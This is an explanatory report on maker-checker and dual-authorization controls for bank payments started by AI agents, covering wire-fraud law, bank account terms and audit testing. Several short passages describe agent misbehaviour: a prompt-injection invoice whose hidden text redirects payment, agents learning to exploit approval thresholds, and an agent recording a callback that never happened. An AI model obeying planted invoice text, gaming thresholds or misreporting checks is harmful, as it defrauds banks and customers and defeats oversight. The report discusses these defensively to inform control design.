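# Maker-checker and dual-control approval for actions initiated by AI agents in banks

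## How maker-checker works and what an AI agent changes

Maker-checker is a control in which one party, the maker, prepares an action and a different party, the checker, must approve it before it takes effect. Banks apply it to payments and to changes in their records, such as a customer's address or a supplier's account number. Bankers also call it four-eyes. For payments, they usually call it dual authorization, meaning two separately authenticated approvals before the money leaves.

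Banks are now bringing AI agents into this work. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans steps and acts through tools, such as a payment interface or a customer-record system. Goss, Ilyasov and colleagues, writing for the consultancy Deloitte, report that one in three financial institutions are budgeting for such systems. An agent can read an invoice and prepare the payment much as a clerk does. It is less clear whether one employee's approval then protects the bank as well as two people did, because that depends on why banks required two people.

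### From clay envelopes to banking software

Anderson's *Banking and Bookkeeping*, a chapter of his 2020 textbook *Security Engineering*, begins its history of bookkeeping in the ancient Middle East. Warehouse keepers recorded a farmer's deposit with clay tokens, sealed the tokens in a clay envelope, and broke the seal only in front of a witness. Medieval merchants later developed double-entry bookkeeping, recording every transaction in two books. All but the smallest firms gave the books to different clerks, so a clerk who wanted to hide a theft usually needed a colleague's help.

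People guarding physical valuables reached the same idea using locks. In 1855 a shipment of gold went by rail and sea from London to Paris in safes with two locks each. During the train journey, the railway company kept one key in London and the other in Folkestone. Thieves got the gold anyway. According to Pedersen's *Two-Person Control* (2017), an insider supplied a wax impression of the London key, and the gang's planner copied the Folkestone key, which a railway employee kept in an unlocked cupboard. In 1904 a committee of the American Bankers' Association advised safe-deposit companies to open and close the vault in the presence of two persons. By 1914 a safe deposit box ordinarily opened only with two keys, the customer's and the company's. The Code of Federal Regulations (*12 CFR 150.230*) still requires US federal savings institutions to put the assets they manage for others in the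 joint custody or control of at least two officers or employees.

When banks moved their ledgers onto computers, the two clerks became two user accounts. In April 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney presented a formal model of the practice. They proposed a policy of separation of duties, well-formed transactions and an audit trail, according to the *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* from NIST, the US standards agency. A permission in their model has three parts: a user, a procedure, and the data the user may run it on. A clerk's account can therefore run "enter payment" on the supplier ledger but not "release payment". The system also has to record which payments one person has approved and another must still approve.

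The model keeps the books in balance, but as Anderson points out, it does not stop anyone from paying money into the wrong account. A misdirected payment still balances, so only the checker's judgment can stop it.

Automation can also remove the control by accident. In another of Anderson's examples, some Californian banks installed new cheque-processing equipment and began ignoring customers' requests that their cheques carry two signatures.

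### What the checker is for, and when checking works

Banks want a checker for three reasons. A checker can catch an honest error, such as a misplaced decimal point or an invoice the bank has already paid. A checker also makes it harder for one insider to commit fraud. The FDIC's *Internal Routine and Controls*, part of the US deposit insurer's manual for bank examiners, tells management to divide the work so that "one person cannot dominate a transaction from inception to completion". Finally, a checker limits the damage from one stolen password, because two sets of credentials are harder to steal than one, as Roberts writes in an American Banker opinion piece, *To stop scammers, banks should offer dual approval of transactions*.

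Dual control makes fraud harder, but not impossible. Anderson describes a fraud that grew quickly in the 2010s, in which criminals took over the computers of two accounts clerks at the same firm and sent many four-figure payments, small enough to escape the bank's attention. He puts the typical haul at half a million dollars. If the firm's machines all have the same configuration, a method that works on one clerk's computer may well work on the other's.

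So the control works only under certain conditions, and there are four.

The checker has to be independent of the maker, which includes using separate equipment. Wells Fargo (2023) warns business customers that dual custody, its term for dual authorization, is ineffective if both users work on the same device.

The checker has to see the evidence for the action and know what a normal case looks like. A manager who sees only "£48,000, approve or reject?" has almost nothing to base a decision on.

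Checking also takes time. Anderson describes a "compliance budget", the limited effort that staff will spend on security routines that get in the way of their work. If a bank demands more than that, staff carry out the checks only as a formality.

Finally, the checker needs the authority to refuse. Controls fail when overbearing managers or helpful subordinates bypass them. Pedersen retells an extreme case, the 2004 Northern Bank robbery in Belfast. Kidnappers threatened the families of two officials who held keys to the vault, so neither could refuse and the second keyholder added no protection. The officials let the gang take £26.5 million.

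### One payment of £48,000

Suppose a mid-sized bank owes £48,000 to the firm that maintains its cash machines. The amounts and limits in this example are invented, but the steps follow the ordinary purchasing process.

An accounts clerk matches the invoice with the purchase order and with the branch-operations team's record that the work took place, then enters the supplier, the amount and the date. The software fills in the account number from the supplier record, which is part of the bank's master data, the standing records that later transactions rely on. It then saves the payment as pending, without moving any money.

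The accounts manager opens the pending payment under his own login and reads both the invoice and the clerk's entry. He checks that the amount agrees with the order, that the bank has not already paid the invoice, and that the account number matches the one on file. The payment is within his £50,000 approval limit, so he may approve it, reject it or send it back with a question.

If the checker approves, the software confirms that the maker is a different user and that the checker's limit covers the amount, then releases the payment.

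The next day, an employee who neither entered nor approved the payment reconciles it by comparing the ledger with the paying account's statement. At the end of the month, the branch-operations manager sees £48,000 charged to her budget. She knows whether anyone serviced the cash machines, so she is another check against a fake supplier. Anderson calls this wider pattern *prevent, detect, recover*. He thinks splitting a process among people with different jobs often matters more than having two people approve the same thing, because it separates knowledge as well as access.

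*The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a paper on agents in small and medium-sized companies, sets out a blueprint for putting an AI agent in the clerk's place. The agent extracts the invoice data, checks the supplier record, compares the invoice with the purchase order and the goods receipt, flags mismatches and prepares a proposal for approval. It cannot release a payment above a threshold on its own, and it cannot change master data. Finance employees remain accountable for the posting and the payment.

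The organization chart changes little when an AI agent initiates actions. The manager still approves, the software still releases, and the reconciler still compares records, but the work that reaches them is different.

The first change an AI agent brings is greater speed and volume, which is why the bank buys it. Suppose a clerk entered 40 payments a day and a manager spent three minutes checking each one, or two hours in total. If the agent enters 400, the same care takes twenty hours, so the bank must hire more checkers, shorten each check or let some payments through unchecked. Goss and colleagues expect that a human at every step could defeat the purpose of the agent, but they also warn of rubber-stamping in high-volume work. A bank cannot fully address both concerns with the staff it had before.

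An agent that follows a wrong rule also repeats the error on every invoice the rule covers, whereas a clerk who misreads a line mispays one supplier. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on finding the causes of agent failures, includes an example in which a user asks an agent to validate a $45,000 supplier invoice. The agent retrieves a version of the payment procedure last updated in January 2024 and treats the invoice under the rules for amounts below $50,000. *TRACE* identifies that lookup as the root cause of the failure.

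*DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a set of safety tests for agents inside companies, contains a similar trap. An accounts-payable supervisor asks the agent to register a payment of 86,400 and, if it is within her limit, to approve it. The table the agent would naturally open first lists her limit as 100,000, but a change notice that took effect four days earlier cut it to 50,000. The agent should therefore register the payment and pass it to the finance manager instead of approving it. Both cases are constructed, so they illustrate a mechanism but do not show how often it occurs.

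The same thing could happen with the £48,000 payment. If the bank lowered the manager's limit from £50,000 to £40,000 last week and the agent still uses the old table, the agent will send him every payment between £40,000 and £50,000, including this one. Each will look routine because it resembles the last. The release software will block them all if it holds the current limit, but if the limit exists only in the document that the agent consults, the payments will go out.

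An agent can also be misled by instructions hidden in documents. A language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, and it does not reliably tell them apart. A criminal could send an invoice with a line of white type on a white background telling any AI system to pay a different account. A clerk would not have seen that line, and the manager who opens the same invoice will not see it either. Goss and colleagues list crafted inputs like this among the ways attackers could get an agent to take unauthorized actions. The blueprint's ban on changing master data helps here, because the hidden line is much less likely to redirect the payment if the account number can come only from the supplier record. But a manager who relies on the agent's own summary of the invoice is no longer checking independently, because anything that misled the agent will also have shaped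 the summary.

The last difference is that a clerk has a salary and a reputation to lose, and much of a bank's internal control relies on this. The FDIC wants banks to check employment references and to screen out people with convictions for dishonesty. It also wants every employee away from work for two consecutive weeks a year, because embezzlers usually have to be present to keep a fraud hidden. These controls don't work on software. Kolt (2025) argues in *Governing AI Agents*, a study of agents through the economics and law of delegation, that rewards and penalties work through self-interest, which AI agents arguably lack, and that the problem with agents is often one of competence. A bank can switch an agent off or narrow its permissions, but it cannot deter the agent with the threat of being caught.

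An AI agent has no gambling debts or other personal motives for fraud, so a dishonest maker is less of a concern. But Goss and colleagues raise the possibility that several agents working together could learn to exploit approval thresholds without being told to, and the people around the agent still have the same motives as before. An employee who can edit the agent's instructions and also approve its payments controls the transaction from beginning to end, even though the log shows a separate maker and checker.

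### How much authority the agent has

An agent used for payments can have different levels of authority. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) distinguishes four: assist, recommend, act with approval, and act autonomously. In wealth management, for instance, an agent might retrieve information, recommend an allocation, carry out a rebalancing that someone has approved, or rebalance the portfolio on its own. The table applies these levels to the £48,000 invoice.

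| Level | What the agent does | Employees who act before the money moves |
|---|---|---|
| Assist | Finds the invoice, the order and the supplier record | Two: maker and checker |
| Recommend | Drafts the payment for a clerk to review and enter | Two: maker and checker |
| Act with approval | Enters the payment, which goes out once the manager approves | One: the checker |
| Act alone | Enters and releases the payment | None |

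When an agent moves from "recommend" to "act with approval", the number of people who have looked at the invoice drops from two to one. The change is easy to underrate because a human approves in both cases, so both sound like maker-checker. The FDIC defines segregation of duties as two or more *individuals* completing a transaction, and the federal rule on joint custody specifies officers or employees. Read literally, neither allows an agent to count as one of the two.

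The FDIC regards well-designed automated controls as generally superior to manual ones, and a bank can use software to match invoices without abandoning four-eyes. But the FDIC's examples are fixed rules, such as an automatic hold on a dormant account that a second person must lift. Such a rule works the same way each time, and an auditor can read it. Han argues that when an auditor can neither follow an agent's reasoning nor reproduce its decision, approval becomes "performative". On that view, a bank should treat the agent as a source of proposals that need checking, not as a substitute for a second employee's care. That seems safer until a bank can show that its agent catches what its clerks used to catch. Tiers, which are classes of action that share an approval rule, set how much authority the agent has for each action.

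### The bank's agent and the customer's agent

All of this assumes that the agent belongs to the bank. The Business Times' *AI agents not something to be ‘let loose’ on customers’ life savings* reports that UOB, a Singapore bank, had 30 such agents in November 2026, which helped staff with customer screening, fraud detection and customer service. A bank can give its own agent a separate identity, restrict its tools, log what it does and choose who checks it.

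A customer's agent operates from outside the bank and often logs in with the customer's password. Hunton's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026), an update from a law firm, explains that this worries banks because their systems cannot tell the agent from the customer, so the agent has all the customer's permissions, no limits of its own and no separate audit trail. In October 2026, after Meta launched its Muse assistant, JPMorgan Chase, Charles Schwab and Citigroup each said that they would not let outside agents act inside customers' accounts, though read-only access through approved connections continues. Wells Fargo instead changed its terms, and from 24 November 2026 it treats every transaction that a customer's agent initiates as authorized by the customer.

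Banks have a financial motive as well as a security one. Hunton lists their fear that agents would move household savings to accounts that pay more interest, which by one estimate would cost banks $47 billion a year. The control problem is still real, because banks generally do not offer dual approval to retail customers, as Roberts notes, so an agent with a household's password is a maker with no checker. A business customer with dual authorization is better protected, as long as it gives the agent one of the two logins and keeps the other for an employee.

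## Dual authorization of wire transfers since 1989

Giving an agent one login and an employee the other makes theft harder, but a fraudulent wire may still get through, and then either the company or its bank must bear the loss. In the United States, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that each state enacts for itself, determines which. All fifty states and the District of Columbia have adopted Article 4A in nearly the same words, according to *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a note by the law firm Goodwin.

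Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code dates from 1989, when businesses and banks were wiring more than a trillion dollars a day and no comprehensive body of law set out their rights and duties. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, recounts this history in *Choice Escrow and Land Title, LLC v. BancorpSouth Bank* (2014), one of the two leading cases on fraudulent wire transfers. Article 4A mainly concerns businesses, while the federal Electronic Fund Transfer Act covers most electronic transfers from consumers' accounts.

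### Who bears the loss

Article 4A places the loss on the bank by default. If a thief sends a wire in a company's name, section 4A-204 requires the bank to refund the money with interest. A company that fails to report the problem within a reasonable time, at most 90 days, loses the interest but keeps its right to the refund.

The bank can shift the loss to the company under section 4A-202(a) by proving that the company authorized the order or is bound by it under the law of agency, the rules on when one party's acts bind another. The Eighth Circuit has called this rare, because the bank sees only an electronic message and usually cannot tell who sent it.

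Banks therefore depend on the other way, the security procedure. Section 4A-201 defines this as a procedure that the bank and its customer agree on to verify that a payment order comes from the customer. It can consist of codes, passwords, encryption or callbacks. Checks that the bank runs without the customer's agreement do not count. If the agreed procedure is commercially reasonable, section 4A-202(b) makes an order effective as the customer's own "whether or not authorized", in the wording of the Arizona Legislature's *Authorized and verified payment orders*. For this to apply, the bank must also prove that it accepted the order in good faith and followed both the procedure and any written instruction from the customer limiting the orders it may accept.

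A court decides whether a procedure is commercially reasonable. Under section 4A-202(c), it considers the customer's expressed wishes, what the bank knew about the customer (including the usual size, type and frequency of its payments), the alternatives the bank offered, and the procedures that similar banks and customers use. Under the official comment to the Code, the procedure must be reasonable for the particular customer and bank but need not be the best available.

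If a customer refuses a commercially reasonable procedure offered by the bank and agrees in writing to be responsible for orders that pass a weaker one, the customer bears the loss when the weaker one fails.

Under section 4A-203, the customer can still recover the money if it proves that the fraudulent order was not caused by anyone it had entrusted with payments, or by anyone who got into its systems or obtained the necessary information from a source it controlled. It could therefore recover if an outsider committed the fraud by breaking into the bank, but not if the fraud was carried out through a virus on the computer of one of its own clerks.

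In 2022 the Code's sponsors revised Sections 4A-201 and 4A-202. Under Section 4A-201, a security procedure may now impose duties on the customer as well as the bank, and requiring orders to come from a known email address, IP address or telephone number is not by itself a security procedure. Section 4A-202(b) correspondingly requires the bank to show that it met its own obligations under the procedure. The Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders* has the newer wording. A company whose two approvers share a password will now find it harder to argue that the bank failed to follow the procedure.

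### Two thefts with different results

The courts in both leading cases relied partly on guidance from the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), through which US bank supervisors write common standards. Its 2005 guidance, *Authentication in an Internet Banking Environment*, distinguished three kinds of proof of identity: something the user knows (such as a password), has (such as a card), or is (such as a fingerprint). The supervisors considered one kind alone inadequate for moving money to other people, and recommended combining at least two.

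Patco, a construction company, banked with Ocean Bank, a division of People's United Bank. Over seven days in 2009, thieves who could answer Patco's security questions made six withdrawals totalling $588,851.26, according to Justia's *Patco Constr. Co., Inc. v. People's United Bank* (2012). The bank's software flagged each one as unusually high-risk because the timing, amount and location did not fit Patco's habits. The bank did not tell Patco, and the payments went through. The bank blocked or recovered $243,406.83, which left about $345,000 missing.

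The trial court sided with the bank. In July 2012 the First Circuit, another federal appeals court, reversed that decision and held that the bank's security was not commercially reasonable. In her opinion, Chief Judge Sandra Lynch criticized the bank for asking its security questions on every electronic transaction above $1 (*Revived suit over bank security measures potentially opens door to more cases*, 2012). This made the answers easier to steal, because each time an employee typed one, a virus that records keystrokes had another chance to capture it. The bank then ignored its own warnings.

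Day Pitney's *Court Rules Bank's Security Procedures Were Not Commercially Reasonable* (2012) notes that the court ruled this way even though the technology Ocean Bank had chosen fully complied with the FFIEC guidance. Patco had not yet won its money, because the First Circuit sent the case back for the lower court to determine what duties, if any, Article 4A placed on Patco.

BancorpSouth offered much better protection to Choice Escrow, a Missouri company that held money for property buyers until closing. The bank provided passwords and software that recognized employees' computers, and offered daily limits and dual control, its name for dual authorization, as options. Choice turned down both options and signed a waiver of dual control.

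In November 2009 one of Choice's underwriters warned the company about thieves who stole passwords and wired money abroad. A Choice director forwarded the warning to BancorpSouth and asked whether the bank could restrict foreign wires. A bank employee replied that it could not, and that "the solution is dual control". The director refused again, writing that one colleague was often alone in the office and that dual control would be "really tough unless we all shared pass words".

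Four months later a virus on an employee's computer gave a thief her login and let him imitate her machine. On 17 March 2010 he wired $440,000 to a bank in Cyprus. Choice sued its bank and lost. The trial judge focused on Choice's written refusal of dual control, according to *Missouri Court Rules Against $440,000 Cyberheist Victim* (2013). In 2014 the Eighth Circuit agreed that Choice had to bear the loss and revived the bank's claim that Choice should pay its legal fees.

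The appeal judges accepted that passwords and computer recognition together, which satisfied the 2005 guidance, may no longer have been enough by 2010. The bank won because it had also offered Choice dual control. The judges rejected Choice's staffing objection because the second user could have approved the wire hours later and Choice could have authorized more employees.

Choice also argued that someone at the bank should have noticed the wire because its memo line read "invoice:equipment", an odd purchase for an escrow company. The judges replied that BancorpSouth had about 400,000 checking customers and could not be expected to know the business of each, and that its employees' job was to route orders that had passed the agreed checks. They contrasted BancorpSouth's conduct with that in *Experi-Metal v. Comerica*, a 2011 case in which a bank allowed $5 million of overdrafts on an account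 that usually had a zero balance.

The two decisions are compatible. Ocean Bank did not act on specific warnings, while BancorpSouth twice offered a control that would probably have stopped the theft. But the decisions are limited precedent. Bernstein Shur (2014), a law firm, said they were the only two federal appeals decisions on Article 4A at the time, and suggested that most companies settle with their banks or find the loss too small to sue over.

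### What supervisors asked for next

In 2011 the FFIEC published a supplement that moved banks toward layered security, in which several controls operate at different points in a transaction so that if one fails, the others can still protect the money. The supplement warned against relying on basic security questions and listed dual customer authorization through different access devices among the effective controls.

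The FFIEC replaced both documents in August 2021 with *Authentication and Access to Financial Institution Services and Systems*. The new guidance covers a bank's employees, outside contractors and software accounts as well as its customers. It favours multifactor authentication or controls of equivalent strength. It predates the AI agents that banks now use, but by the same logic a bank should know which users are software and limit what they can access.

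Authentication establishes which account sent an order, and even this is harder with an agent, which can hold a password and a digital token but has no fingerprint. Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026), which deals with UK and EU rules, describes a workaround in which a person authenticates first and the agent then receives a token limited in time and scope. The token proves that a person was present earlier, but that person may not have reviewed the particular payment, and neither may anyone else.

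### When one of the two users is an agent

Suppose a company has agreed with its bank that one user enters each wire and another approves it. The company gives the first login to an AI agent and the second to its treasurer. When the treasurer approves a wire, the bank receives an order backed by two sets of credentials. Unless the agreement reserves those logins for people, the bank has followed the procedure, even though only one person took part.

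Goodwin considers it largely settled that a customer that shares its login is responsible to the bank for payments made with it, whether by a person or an AI agent. The customer is not responsible if the bank had been told that the authority was withdrawn or if the bank broke its own security procedure. That seems right for business wires, because section 4A-202(b) applies whether or not the sender had authority.

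Authorization under agency law is less certain. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), courts had not yet applied the common law of agency to autonomous AI systems. Gamma Law, a firm cited in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, but They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes*, expects courts to use "functional attribution", which treats a transaction an agent makes under delegated authority as the owner's. Under that approach, a payment would be the owner's even if the agent had misread the invoice.

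The Eighth Circuit's reasons for trusting dual control are weaker when one of the two users is an AI agent. The court expected a thief to need a second, independent set of credentials, but if the agent runs on the treasurer's laptop, one virus may reach both sets. The court also thought it unlikely that two employees would fall for the same scam, but a forged invoice can mislead the agent and then, through the agent's summary, the treasurer. Finally, it expected an unexplained pending order to alert the company, which works better when a clerk enters three wires a day and recognizes each one than when an agent enters sixty.

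A company might use these weaknesses to argue in court that the procedure was no longer commercially reasonable once the bank knew that one of the users was software, since courts consider the circumstances known to the bank. The bank's best defence would be the one BancorpSouth had, the customer's signed refusal of a better procedure. Section 4A-203 looks less promising for the company, because a criminal who manipulates the company's own agent has probably gained access through the company. No court appears to have ruled on either argument.

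### Three ways to arrange the approvals

In a hypothetical $60,000 wire to a supplier, a criminal has sent a convincing invoice with his own account number on it, and the agent accepts the number.

When an agent and one employee share dual control, the agent enters the wire and the treasurer approves it. If she compares the account number with the supplier record, she stops the fraud. If she trusts the agent and skips that check, the money goes out, and the company bears the loss if the bank followed a reasonable procedure in good faith.

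In the second design, the agent drafts the payment, a human maker adopts the draft, and a second human checks it. The agent has no login that can enter a wire. A clerk compares the draft with the invoice and the supplier record, enters the payment under her own name, and the treasurer approves it. The bank sees two human users, so there is no argument about whether software can fill one of the two roles. If both employees miss the false number, the company still pays. The design adds a second chance to catch the fraud, but not if the clerk simply pastes in whatever the agent has drafted.

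An agent can enter the wire under its own login and two employees can then approve it. This arrangement leaves the clearest record of who did what, but a bank system built for ordinary dual control may count the agent's entry as the first of the two steps and release the money after one employee approves. The company should therefore have its agreement with the bank require two approvals by people after the entry. If the bank accepts that term and then releases a wire after one approval, it has not followed the agreed procedure and will struggle to shift the loss to the company.

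| Design | Logins behind the wire | People who review it | Who bears a fraud that gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent plus one employee | The agent's and one employee's | One | The company, if the bank followed the agreed procedure |
| Agent drafts, two employees enter and approve | Two employees' | Two | The company, on the same condition |
| Agent plus two approvers | The agent's and two employees' | Two | The company, unless the bank released the wire without the second human approval the agreement required |

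The last column barely changes, which may surprise a company that adds an approver for legal protection. More human review mostly reduces the chance of a loss without changing who bears it. For large wires and new payees, the second design seems best because someone other than the agent has to go back to the documents before the checker sees anything. The third is a reasonable alternative where the bank can enforce it. The first is defensible for small payments to established suppliers, provided the company counts it as one person's approval. None of them stops a thief who has stolen both approvers' credentials, and a mistake costs more on an instant payment because the bank generally cannot recall it.

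When a bank's own agent pays one of the bank's suppliers, the bank has no customer to whom it can pass the loss. If the agent processes customers' wires, the bank must still follow the agreed procedure for each one. Suppose the agreement requires a callback and the agent records a call that never took place. The bank will probably have to refund the money even if an employee approved the agent's work, because the customer agreed to a callback.

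Agents could also raise what courts expect of banks. The Eighth Circuit excused BancorpSouth from reviewing each wire partly because nobody could read them all. An agent could read every memo line and notice that an escrow company was buying equipment. If most banks start to screen wires this way, customers can point to it as a procedure in general use. Screening also creates a risk for the bank. The court kept its good-faith inquiry narrow because BancorpSouth's checks were automatic and left nothing to employees' discretion, whereas an agent that judges which wires look suspicious brings discretion back. A bank that ignores the agent's warnings could also face a ruling like *Patco*, in which the First Circuit found a bank's security procedures commercially unreasonable partly because the bank did not act on its own system's fraud warnings.

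### The account terms of autumn 2026

In October 2026, several banks announced that they would not let outside agents act inside customers' accounts. Banks then rewrote their online terms without waiting for a court to rule.

JPMorgan Chase prohibited customers from letting third parties log in with their credentials. Under its terms, if a customer does so anyway, the bank may treat the agent's instructions, including mistakes, as the customer's own. Jamie Dimon, the bank's chief executive, said of the terms' purpose, "There's a liability transfer." *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (More) gives the effective date as 27 October, while National Law Review (2026) gives 1 January 2027.

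Citi added a section on third-party agents to its terms in November. The section applies even if the AI service leaks the customer's login and somebody else uses it, and Citi says it has no duty to investigate whether an action went against the customer's instructions. The terms do not cover Citi's own AI tools, according to TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*. PNC's December terms bar agents from making transactions unless the bank specifically permits them, according to EURweb's *Major Banks Warn About AI Access to Customer Accounts*.

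Wells Fargo now treats an agent's transactions as the customer's own. It has kept the right to block particular AI tools, according to its notice *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026). Under the new terms, the bank need not check an agent's authority, and customers who withdraw that authority must keep proof and produce it on request, according to Realtid's Swedish news article *Bankerna*. In the same article, Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked what happens if a customer can prove they told the agent to stop and it carries on.

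For consumers, much of this restates existing law. Goodwin explains that under the federal rules a transfer is presumed authorized if the consumer gave an agent the credentials, even when the agent goes beyond what the consumer intended. The leaked-login clause goes further, since the customer never chose the thief, and it looks the most open to challenge. Hill (2026), in *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*, reports that financial services attorneys expect litigation over agents.

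Section 4A-202(f) prevents a bank and its business customer from contracting out of most of the rules on unauthorized orders. A clause that declares every transaction by an AI agent authorized may help the bank prove what authority the customer gave, but it should not excuse the bank from having a commercially reasonable procedure and following it in good faith.

Small companies should also check whether they have dual control at all. Section 2(c) of the May version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026), which covers the bank's Business Online service, waives any two-signature requirement for electronic transfers. A firm using the service has therefore agreed that any authorized representative can send money online alone, even if its cheques need two signatures. If a representative gives an AI agent the password, the agent can also send money alone.

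## Testing of internal controls since Sarbanes-Oxley

In the United States, listed companies and larger banks have to show every year that their controls work, whereas a court examines a company's payment controls only after money has gone missing.

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404(a) requires a listed company's management to assess the company's internal control over financial reporting (ICFR), the processes meant to keep its financial statements reliable. Section 404(b) requires the company's outside auditor to give its own opinion on those controls, although smaller listed companies are exempt. The Act also set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to write auditing standards and inspect audit firms, and the board issued its first major standard in 2004.

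A similar rule applies to banks whether or not their shares are listed. According to National Law Review's *Reminder of Final Rule Adjusting and Indexing Part 363 Thresholds* (2026), section 36 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act requires banks above certain sizes to have an annual independent audit and an assessment of their ICFR. The FDIC implements this requirement through Part 363 of its regulations and raised the thresholds in November 2025. Crowe's *FDIC Final Rule Adjusts and Indexes Regulatory Thresholds* reports that Part 363 now applies to banks with at least $1 billion of assets, up from $500 million, and requires an audit of ICFR at $5 billion, up from $1 billion. The thresholds apply to assets at the start of the bank's fiscal year and will rise with inflation but never fall.

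When the FDIC proposed the change, it argued that the old thresholds had not moved in decades and had become a burden on small banks. Under the new thresholds, an unlisted bank with $3 billion of assets can put an AI agent into its payments process without an outside auditor's opinion on the controls around it, though it still needs an annual audit of its financial statements.

### Design and operation

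Auditors follow the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, which dates from 2007. An amended version takes effect on 15 December 2026, but it does not change the paragraphs on testing. The auditor starts from the financial statements, works down to the accounts where a material error (one large enough to matter to investors) is reasonably possible, and selects the controls that address that risk. A key control is one the company relies on to prevent or detect such an error. The auditor need not test a second control that duplicates it.

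The auditor tests both the design and the operation of each key control. The design is effective if the control would prevent or detect a material error when people with the necessary authority and competence operate it as prescribed. The operation is effective if the control works that way in practice and the person performing it has that authority and competence. For example, if a bank requires a second approval only for payments above £10,000 and has no check for split invoices, a clerk can enter a £48,000 bill as five payments below that limit, so the design is deficient. If the rule is sound but the manager approves payments without opening the invoices, the operation is deficient.

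AS 2201 ranks tests of a control by the strength of the evidence they provide. From weakest to strongest, they are asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents and re-performing the control. Asking staff is never sufficient alone. The auditor also cannot infer that a control works from the absence of errors in the accounts, so a bank whose agent has never made a known mistake still has to show that its controls over the agent work.

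A deficiency is a material weakness if it leaves a reasonable possibility that a material error will get through. A single material weakness means that the company's ICFR is not effective. The auditor judges whether a material error could get through, even if none has yet.

### Sampling people and testing software once

People don't perform a manual control the same way every time, so an auditor tests a sample of the occasions when it was performed. AS 2201 sets no sample sizes, so audit firms choose their own. For a control that staff perform many times a day, 25 items is a common choice and 60 is a more cautious one.

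If a control fails at rate *p*, the chance that *n* randomly chosen items all pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*. When no failures are found, the 95% upper bound on *p* is the rate at which this chance drops to 5%. For 25 items it is 1 − 0.05^(1/25), or about 11%. An auditor who finds no failures in 25 items can therefore be fairly confident only that the control fails less than about one time in nine.

| Items tested | Failures found | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
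|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 11.3% |
| 25 | 1 | 17.6% |
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 60 | 1 | 7.7% |
| 299 | 0 | 1.0% |

At a bank that makes 100,000 supplier payments a year, a failure rate of 5% would mean 5,000 payments without a proper check, but a skipped check does harm only if the payment was also wrong. If 1% of the payments are wrong and the checker skips 5% of them at random, about 50 wrong payments go unchecked, and the reconciler or the budget owner may catch some of those. Under AS 2201, the auditor also gives an opinion on the company's controls as a whole, not on each one.

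Automated controls need far less testing. In the £48,000 example, the payment system blocked the maker from approving her own payment. An auditor can try this once with a test user and check the setting. A second attempt would add nothing, because the same input gives the same output. AS 2201 lets the auditor carry the result into later years, a practice called benchmarking. To do so, the auditor must confirm that the control has not changed and that the bank's general IT controls, such as those over program changes and access, still work. The auditor must also consider the tables the control reads, because a correct interest calculation gives wrong results if the rate table is corrupted. After some time, the auditor tests the control again.

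### Why an agent fits neither method

Testing a control once is not enough when an AI agent performs it, because a language model usually chooses its words with some randomness, so the agent may match an invoice correctly on Monday and wrongly on Tuesday. *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (Emett, 2026) advises companies to treat such outputs as claims that need validation. COSO, a private body sponsored by five accounting and auditing associations, commissioned the guide. COSO also publishes the framework that companies most commonly use to evaluate their ICFR, according to Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* (2026).

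A bank can reduce variation in an agent's outputs by fixing the model version and minimising its randomness, but the agent will still be harder to test than ordinary software. Ordinary software is easy to test because it is repeatable and because the auditor can read its rules. If a £50,000 limit holds at £49,999 and £50,001, the auditor can conclude that it holds for every other amount. An agent that correctly reads one supplier's invoice might still misread a scanned invoice with a credit note on its second page.

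Sampling the agent's work the way an auditor samples a clerk's is more reasonable, but the usual interpretation of a sample assumes that errors are scattered, and an agent's errors tend to cluster in one kind of invoice. Suppose 2% of a bank's invoices are in a foreign currency. A random sample of 60 has a 30% chance of containing none of them, so the auditor could pass the agent without seeing it handle one.

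The estimate of 50 bad payments also assumes that the agent's failures are unrelated to whether a payment is wrong. If the agent fails mainly on unusual invoices, and most wrong invoices are unusual, it could approve all 1,000 of the bank's bad payments while failing on only 1% of all payments. A random sample of 60 would then contain no failures 55% of the time. An auditor should therefore test unusual invoices deliberately as well as drawing a random sample. I would expect testing 30 unusual invoices to reveal more than testing another 30 random ones for the same money.

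Regulators have left most of this to judgment. Michal Dusza, a deputy chief accountant at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), said in June 2026 that the pace of change made it hard to write anything "prescriptive or definitive" (Ho, 2026, *SEC Staff Eye AI Reminders, Not Prescriptive Rules, for Financial Reporting*). He suggested that his office might issue reminders within months. The PCAOB has asked for public comment on how to update its standards for AI, according to CalCPA, the California accountants' society. KPMG (2026) notes that COSO's guide supports the COSO framework but lacks its authority.

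### When the model changes

An auditor who samples a manager's approvals in June can usually assume that the same manager was still approving payments in the same way in November. AS 2201 lists changes in key personnel as a risk factor. Updating an AI agent's model is like replacing the whole accounts team overnight, but the logins stay the same and the bank may not know about the change.

Besides changing the model, a bank may rewrite the prompt (the agent's standing instructions), add a tool, replace a policy document the agent consults, or lower the confidence score the agent needs to act alone. UWCISA (2026), a University of Waterloo centre for information-systems assurance, warns that a prompt that worked on one version of a model may give materially different results on the next. It advises companies to test and document each update as they would any other significant system change.

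Model updates also weaken the evidence from sampling. If the vendor replaces the model every quarter and the auditor spreads 25 tests over the year, each version gets about six. Six tests without a failure leave an upper bound of 39% on the failure rate. To bring that back to 11%, the auditor needs 25 tests per version, or 100 in all.

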